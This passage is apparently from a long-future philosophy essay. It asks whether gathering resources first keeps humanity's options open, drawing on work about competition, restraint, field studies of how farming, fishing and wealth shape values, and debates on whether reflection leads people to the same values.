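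A worse possibility is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The same commenter put the chance that somebody could cause this at about 40 per cent. If so, a group with a tiny share of resources could threaten everyone else, and the others would need to police all of settled space.

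All these figures are guesses. But even if defence were certain to be easy, competition wouldn't be neutral, because easy defence protects what a group has already claimed. In Sandberg's race, where claims are completely secure, the larger group claims everything and keeps it permanently.

### Competition that rewards cooperation

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, gave a more hopeful account of competition in a December 2025 talk. Plankton compete for the same sunlight in much the same water, yet no single species has replaced all the others. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, which allows many ways of life to coexist.

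Millidge argues that human values came from competition too. Groups whose members cooperate can defeat individuals who don't, so evolution favoured affection for allies and anger at cheats, and societies later developed these feelings into ideas such as duty, honour and justice. AI systems that deal with one another repeatedly might develop similar values. They could even cooperate better than people do, because they could remember every past betrayal and perhaps inspect one another's thoughts.

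According to Millidge, the argument depends on the competitors having roughly equal power, something to gain from trade, and memories of who cheated. They must also be unable to calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them, because otherwise they would not need general rules against it. Very capable AI systems might do the calculation every time, and would then cooperate without having moral values in the usual sense. An agent stronger than all the others together would have little reason to cooperate. A policy of gathering resources first could produce such an agent, and so remove the equality that makes competition benign.

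Millidge's account is a good reason to doubt that competition must destroy everything people care about, but competition on that account still isn't neutral between values. Competition would favour kindness to partners who can return it, though Carlsmith doubts that this kindness would extend to the weak. It would also give little reward to a community that wants to be left alone and has nothing to trade.

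The spread of farming shows that competition can lead people far from what they would have chosen. As Assadi explains in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, early farmers were less well nourished than foragers and had more disease. But farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over it. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Taking up farming let them compete, but it meant giving up the way of life they might have wanted to protect.

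### Restraining the competitors

Assadi argues that three things could prevent competition from deciding the future. These are a world government, strong agreements among many powers, and a defensive advantage so great that communities could ignore their rivals. If each had a 50% chance of arising given that the others had not, the chance of getting none would be one in eight. Assadi doesn't defend any particular estimate, and argues only that dismissing the danger requires very confident views about at least one of the three. In Hanson's *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), the mix of reckless and careful settlers likewise depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

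Restraint can greatly help people with scrupulous values. A rule against taking land by force removes the advantage of those who would do so, without disadvantaging those who never would. Limits on how fast anyone may settle space would allow time for reflection. Redistribution could also correct for differences in growth. In the example of growth at 4 and 5 per cent, the faster-growing group would have to hand over 31 per cent of its holdings after a century to make the shares equal again, and would still have 91 times what it started with.

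Carlsmith concluded that the best futures probably require substantial restraint, at least on agents that want only to grow. The conclusion made him uneasy, and he compared such restraint to the mythical Cronus eating his children to stop them from overthrowing him. It might mean forbidding people to create certain kinds of mind, or permanently controlling every group's growth and weapons. Whoever imposed the limits might also suppress new ideas or make mistakes that nobody else could correct. Carlsmith allowed that unrestrained competition might be less bleak than people fear, since even agents bent on growth would need intelligence and might well be conscious. But he thought the risk of a terrible future was too high to accept.

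Restraint isn't neutral towards the values it holds back, and most people wouldn't want it to be. The larger problem is that an enforcer must be stronger than anyone it restrains, and some group has to gain that strength while competition is still unrestrained. The most likely winners are groups that grow fast, take risks and have few scruples about how they acquire resources. They would have little reason to protect the values of the groups they had just beaten. A scrupulous group could win if it started with a large enough lead, but its restraint would then depend on its own good will.

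An agreement among many powers avoids relying on one enforcer, but the parties need a reason to sign. In Sandberg's race, the larger group gives up half the universe if it agrees to equal shares, so it won't sign once it knows it is ahead. Before anyone knows who will lead, nearly every group has something to gain from guaranteed shares. They could agree on those shares without deciding what to do with them, which would suit people who want to decide on ultimate values later. But they would have to reach the agreement before they began gathering resources.

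## Studies of how gaining resources changes values

An agreement about shares could stop other groups from pushing a value aside, but the people who hold that value might still abandon it while they gather resources. Option preservation relies on people reflecting well at the end of that period, and they will start from whatever values they have by then. Both getting resources and having them could change those values. Researchers have been able to study the two more or less separately, because farmers or fishermen with similar incomes can earn them in very different ways, while lottery winners become richer without having to work differently.

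### Ways of making a living

In the mid-1950s the Chinese government founded two farms, Lianhu and Qukou, 56 kilometres apart in Ningxia, in northern China. Lianhu's farmers grow rice in irrigated paddies. Most of Qukou lies 50 to 100 metres above the Yellow River, too high for cheap irrigation, so its farmers grow wheat. Rice takes about twice as much labour as wheat, and rice farmers depend on one another to manage the water. In *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic*, Talhelm and Dong (2024) treated the two farms as a natural experiment, because the government sent veterans, city youths and ordinary citizens to both with little regard for their background or skills.

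The researchers tested 234 farmers, most of whom had grown up on the farms. In one task, people drew circles for themselves and their relatives, and the wheat farmers drew themselves larger by comparison. In another, participants imagined a business deal and could pay to reward or punish the other party. The rice farmers favoured friends over strangers more strongly, mainly because they punished dishonest strangers more harshly. They were also more likely to pair a rabbit with a carrot rather than a cat, a choice that psychologists associate with collectivist cultures. The differences were modest, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.18, but they had appeared within about 70 years. How much rice a person had grown that year made no detectable difference, so the habits seem to be shared by the community and not just a product of each person's latest work.

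Talhelm and Dong could not sample the farmers at random and did not register their analysis in advance. The difference in pairing is statistically clear only after adjusting for characteristics such as age and the mother's education, and no clear difference appeared when people drew friends instead of relatives. The study compared only one farm of each kind, so some other difference between the two communities could also explain the result.

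A comparison from Brazil has more sites but no random assignment. On one stretch of coast, rough water and heavy nets force fishermen to work in crews. On a lake about 50 kilometres away, fishermen work alone in small boats. In *Ode to the sea*, Gneezy, Leibbrandt and List (2014) had 321 participants from the two areas play games for substantial sums. In one game, three players could each put up to ten points into a common pot, and every point in the pot paid each player half a point. Each point contributed therefore left the giver half a point worse off and the group as a whole half a point better off. The sea fishermen contributed more than the lake fishermen, trusted their partners more, and gave more to an orphanage outside their own community.

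The lake and sea fishermen earned about the same, so wealth doesn't explain the difference. Women who didn't fish behaved alike in both places, which suggests that the cause is the work and not the region, and that habits learned in the boats, unlike those on the rice farm, had not spread to the rest of the community. In an earlier study of the same villages, Leibbrandt, Gneezy and List (2013) found that lake fishermen were more eager than sea fishermen to compete as individuals, but not in teams, and that this difference emerged with experience of the work. But only three sites were on the coast, and the sea fishermen played all the games in one session, while the lake fishermen played them in two.

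Some effects of this kind may last for centuries. The economist Ester Boserup proposed in 1970 that the plough changed how people thought about women. Ploughing takes upper-body strength and is hard to combine with looking after children, so men did more of the field work and women did more of the work at home. People came to see this arrangement as natural. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, combined records of pre-industrial farming with modern surveys. They found that descendants of plough users have less equal attitudes about gender roles today, and that fewer of the women among them have jobs, own firms or enter politics.

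Societies that already favoured men may have been more likely to adopt the plough. To test this, Alesina and colleagues predicted plough use from whether the land suited crops such as wheat, which benefit from ploughing, or crops such as millet, which benefit much less, and got similar results. They also studied children of immigrants in Europe and the United States. Among children who grew up under the same laws and in the same labour market, those whose ancestors had used the plough still held beliefs less supportive of equality between men and women.

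Later work mostly supports the link between the plough and women's position across countries. Vu (2025), in *Revisiting the ancient origins of gender inequality*, found that it held up with other measures of women's position, and that the plough had no clear effect on men's employment. A reanalysis of *On the Origins of Gender Roles* by Baiardi and Naghi (2024), listed in FORRT's catalogue of replications, estimated an even larger effect on women's employment. The result for immigrants' children is less secure, because it became much less precise when Vu allowed for the possibility that some peoples hold on to traditions more tightly than others. In a wider sample of migrants, Vu found signs that the plough's influence is weaker among people whose ancestors lived through unstable climates, perhaps because older traditions were less useful to those ancestors.

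People presumably took up the plough to grow food, and the Chinese government set up state farms partly to bring new land into use. Any effect on attitudes to women or strangers was a by-product. A civilisation that spends centuries gathering resources will also have to organise the work, whether through large crews who rely on each other or through prospectors who compete. How it organises the work might settle part of its character without anyone having discussed it.

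### Coming to own more

Owning more might change people even if their work stays the same. In 1981, about 1,800 families occupied wasteland on the edge of Buenos Aires, believing it belonged to the state. It actually had private owners, and in 1984 the province passed a law to compensate the owners and transfer the land to the occupants. Eight owners accepted the money, but five went to court, and four of those cases were still unresolved two decades later. Some families therefore received legal titles, while similar families nearby who had arrived at the same time did not.

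In *Property Rights and Beliefs* (2004), an early version of their study, Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky analysed answers from 313 households that had arrived before the owners made their decisions. They also hired a polling firm to ask residents across Buenos Aires the same questions.

| Percentage who said that... | Squatters without titles | Squatters with titles | Buenos Aires residents |
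|---|---|---|---|
| a person can succeed alone | 32 | 44 | 44 |
| money is important for happiness | 49 | 67 | 67 |
| people who make an effort end up better off | 74 | 79 | 73 |
| one can trust other people | 30 | 41 | 48 |

Only the difference about effort was too small to be statistically clear. Adjusting for income, education and house size hardly changed the results, so the title itself seems to matter. The published version, *The Formation of Beliefs* (Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky, 2007), reported the same general pattern. The researchers had to keep the questions simple because many respondents had little schooling. Most of the questions concern how the world works, not what is worth having. The question about money and happiness comes closest to asking about final goals, and its answers changed the most.

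A housing programme in Rio de Janeiro had a different effect. It chose beneficiaries by lottery, and Bueno, Nunes and Zucco (2022), in *Making the Bourgeoisie?*, surveyed 3,000 people who had entered. Winners who were still waiting to move were more individualistic than losers and less supportive of redistribution. Winners whose homes had been ready for at least six years had, if anything, moved slightly the other way. The researchers had predicted that winners would become more conservative only after some years in their new homes.

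Interviews suggested that dealing with the programme's officials had given the recent winners a worse view of the state. Bueno and colleagues concluded that the process of getting a home shaped people's values more than owning it did. This explanation fits the evidence from farming and fishing, but it came from exploratory analysis and is less certain than the survey results. The effect may also be temporary, but the surveys compared recent winners with early ones and did not follow the same people over time.

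Studies of cash lotteries come closest to isolating the effect of wealth itself. In *Pocketbook Politics*, Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,362 Swedish players five to 22 years after their draws, without mentioning lotteries in the instructions. Winners of large prizes were more opposed to taxes on wealth, property and inheritance. But they showed no clear change in their views on redistribution or the role of government, or in whether they placed themselves on the left or the right. The researchers also found no change in moral values, which they measured by asking how far people could justify various kinds of behaviour.

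The Swedish estimate for moral values is precise enough to make it unlikely that each extra $100,000 relaxed people's moral attitudes by more than about 0.03 standard deviations. But if the effect grows in proportion to the prize, winning $1 million could still relax them by about a third of a standard deviation, and a civilisation could become richer by a far larger factor.

Powdthavee and Oswald (2014), in *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?*, found a broader political shift among British lottery winners. They followed the same people from year to year and had data on 541 wins of £500 or more. A win of that size moved people about 0.13 points towards the Conservatives on a seven-point scale of party support, and the effect was much larger for men. Powdthavee and Oswald suggest self-interest as the reason, but £500 seems too little to change how much most people would gain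 from lower taxes. The study also lacked data on how many tickets each person had bought.

*Does Wealth Reduce Support for Redistribution?* (Andersen, Franklin and colleagues, 2023) found that winning a home in a lottery in Ethiopia did not change people's general attitudes to redistribution or inequality. But winners were less willing to tax homeowners and saw luck as less important to economic success. In Sweden, winners of large prizes, if anything, saw luck as more important.

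Becoming richer therefore seems to affect people's views on their own taxes more reliably than it affects their morals. If the same is true of the school-leaver who takes a job before choosing a career, the habits they pick up at work are more likely than their savings to put them off nursing. That would support a policy of holding resources more than a policy of acquiring them.

### Energy and moral values

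The historian Ian Morris applied a similar idea to all of human history in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). He recalls seeing an old man in a Greek village in 1982 riding home on a donkey while his wife walked beside him carrying a heavy sack. When someone asked why she wasn't riding, the man answered that she didn't have a donkey. Morris came to think that this attitude, which shocked the visiting students, made sense in a farming society.

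On this theory, people everywhere care about things like fairness and loyalty, but interpret them in ways that suit how their society captures energy. Foragers move around and can't accumulate much, and they generally disapprove of large differences in wealth and power. Farming societies depended on people obeying landlords and kings, and most came to see hierarchy as right. Economies that run on fossil fuels need educated workers who can move between jobs, and their people tend to favour political and sexual equality but tolerate a good deal of economic inequality. Morris sums up the pattern as "each age gets the thought it needs", and explains it largely by competition, since groups whose values suited their source of energy tended to displace the rest.

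Such a broad theory is hard to test because there have been few independent transitions between these ways of life. Ancient Athens is also an awkward case, since it was a farming society that gave male citizens political equality. The same volume includes replies to Morris from four critics. The classicist Richard Seaford suspected that the idea of each age getting the thought it needs was ideological, because it suggests that we need whichever ideas are now dominant. The historian Jonathan Spence wanted more about what people's lives were like, and the novelist Margaret Atwood asked what would happen if modern civilisation collapsed.

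The philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguished between the values people actually hold and the values they ought to hold. People who hold a value think it is correct, and would find it hard to keep holding it if they believed it was merely what their economy required. Korsgaard also suggested that farming may have distorted people's values by allowing some of them to amass property and power, which they then had to justify. Morris was not persuaded that there were any correct values beyond the ones people have actually held.

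Both views are uncomfortable for someone who wants to gather resources first. If Morris is right, a society that captures a billion times as much energy as ours will have values suited to that much energy, and will use them to decide what the energy is for. If Korsgaard's suggestion is right, accumulating resources can corrupt people's judgment for thousands of years. But her view leaves more hope for reflection, because under it people can discover that they were wrong.

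### Changes that people might welcome

A change in values isn't necessarily a loss. Squatters with secure titles may have become more trusting because they had better reason to trust people. A sea fisherman who learned that his generosity came from years of hauling nets with a crew might well be glad of it. But a man who believed that women should stay at home might give up that belief on learning that it came from the needs of ploughing, which have nothing to do with office work.

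One way to judge a changed value is to ask whether people would keep it once they understood where it came from. But the people answering have already changed. If the sea fishermen and the lake fishermen each approve of their own habits, both groups pass the test. The field studies can't show whether either group would approve, because they recorded what people thought and did, not what they would think after long reflection.

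Findings about individuals and villages may also not apply to whole civilisations, where the effects could be larger. A lottery winner can hear objections from people who haven't won, but if everybody becomes rich together, nobody is left to argue for the old way of life. The difference in thinking style between the two Chinese farms was also only 28 per cent of the difference between northern and southern China, perhaps because rice villages in the south have had many generations to build institutions, such as family clans, that reinforce their thinking style. On the other hand, a civilisation that knows gaining resources can change its values can watch for this, unlike the first people to use ploughs.

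The studies provide even less evidence about AI systems that gather resources for humanity. Such systems don't get their values from growing up in a community, as people in fishing villages do, and their developers might be able to keep their goals fixed while they work. But if a system is waiting for people to tell it what to do, those people's values can still change in the meantime. None of these studies covers people who never have to work or cooperate because machines provide everything.

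### Whether reflection leads to the same place

Even if reflection eventually led everybody to the same values, these changes could still matter a great deal if people made an irreversible decision first. Suppose that one way of gathering resources leaves 30 per cent of people in favour of a communal future, and another leaves 70 per cent in favour. Suppose also that reflection moves both societies towards 40 per cent, closing a quarter of the remaining gap in each generation. After two generations, the figures are 34 and 57 per cent, so if each society then held a binding majority vote, they would choose opposite futures. After ten generations, the figures are about 39 and 42 per cent, and the way each society gathered its resources makes little difference.

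Carlsmith's *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021) gives reasons to doubt that reflection would converge, even for one person. The essay examines the view that what is valuable for someone is whatever they would value under ideal conditions, for example if they knew all the facts and had unlimited time to think. Those conditions could be specified in many ways. One version of a person might spend a thousand years alone with books while another spends them arguing with friends, and the two could end up with different values. Each might think the other had gone wrong.

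Asking the person's idealised self which procedure is best doesn't help, because different procedures produce different idealised selves, who may give different answers. Carlsmith still thinks reflection can help people learn facts, notice inconsistencies and drop beliefs that they held only through confusion. But at some point they may have to choose what to become, with no further fact about themselves to settle the choice. If humanity is undecided, the way it has lived until then could easily affect that choice.

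Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill made a related argument about whole societies in *Convergence and Compromise*, a chapter of *Better Futures*. For convergence to lead to a very good future, most people would have to arrive at the right view and be motivated to act on it. People who start with different attitudes have little reason to end up in agreement if there are no moral facts independent of those attitudes. Even if there are such facts, people might discover them and not care enough to act on them.

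They also warn against taking comfort from how much people agree today. People with very different ideals all want less disease and poverty, partly because health and wealth serve so many purposes. Once technology has provided these, people will have to decide what to do with the remaining resources, and that is where their ideals differ most. This is a serious problem for the usefulness reply. Because resources serve almost every goal, people's values can look closer than they are, and the disagreement may not become obvious until somebody already has the resources.

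A defender of convergence can point out that people have never had the chance to reflect under good conditions. Most moral disagreement has involved factual mistakes, self-interest or group loyalty, and much of it might disappear without these. The abolition of slavery in many different societies is some evidence for this. But people can also come to agree for other reasons. *Is Rice Farming Still Shaping The Way People Think?*, on Springer Nature's Research Communities site, describes newcomers whose style of thinking came to resemble that of the local people over time. They may just have been fitting in. If one way of life spread across the world while humanity was gathering resources, everyone might end up with the same values, but those values might have been quite different if another way of life had spread.

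People also need time to reflect while their mistakes can still be reversed. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, another chapter of *Better Futures*, MacAskill considers the objection that nothing people do now will matter in the very long run, because later events will undo its effects. In the past, rulers died, new generations rejected their parents' ideas, and rivals overthrew regimes that had stopped adapting. MacAskill argues that advanced technology could weaken all these sources of change. AI systems could enforce an institution's original rules indefinitely, people or digital minds who never died could keep their values, and those in power could design their successors to agree with them.

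Vu's finding about unstable climates suggests a further worry, though migrants' attitudes are only weak evidence about the future of civilisation. If traditions persist most strongly where conditions stay the same, a society that used its resources to make itself very stable might also preserve habits it picked up while acquiring those resources. The conditions for MacAskill's viatopia include stability, reflection and a wide variety of possible futures, and these could conflict with each other.

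If reflection does not converge, the usefulness reply can fail even when gathering resources improves the prospects of every value people now hold. Suppose that humanity is equally likely to choose a communal future or an independent one, and could now realise 40 per cent of whichever it chose. The expected realisation of each is then 20 per cent. Humanity could double what it could realise either by gathering resources in crews, which would make it more likely to choose a communal future, or by having individuals compete, which would make it more likely to choose an independent one.

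| Way of gathering resources | Prospects of a communal future | Prospects of an independent future |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% × 40% = 20% | 50% × 40% = 20% |
| In crews | 60% × 80% = 48% | 40% × 80% = 32% |
| In competition | 40% × 80% = 32% | 60% × 80% = 48% |

Both ways of gathering resources pass the all-gain test, because each future's prospects rise from 20 per cent to at least 32, but they fail the equal-gain test. Whoever decides how to organise the work therefore favours one future over the other, perhaps without meaning to. If reflection brought the chances back to 50 per cent in time, both futures would have prospects of 40 per cent, however humanity had gathered the resources.

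Nobody knows how far reflection makes people's values converge, so it would be prudent to rely on that convergence as little as possible. Humanity could do more of its reflecting before it gathers most of its resources, while its values are still close to its current ones. But people would then be starting from today's prejudices and would have fewer resources to think with. Alternatively, different communities could gather resources in different ways, so that no single kind of work shaped everyone's values. This variety would preserve more values for later reflection, but a society that judged policies only by how many resources they produced would have no reason to give up resources for it.
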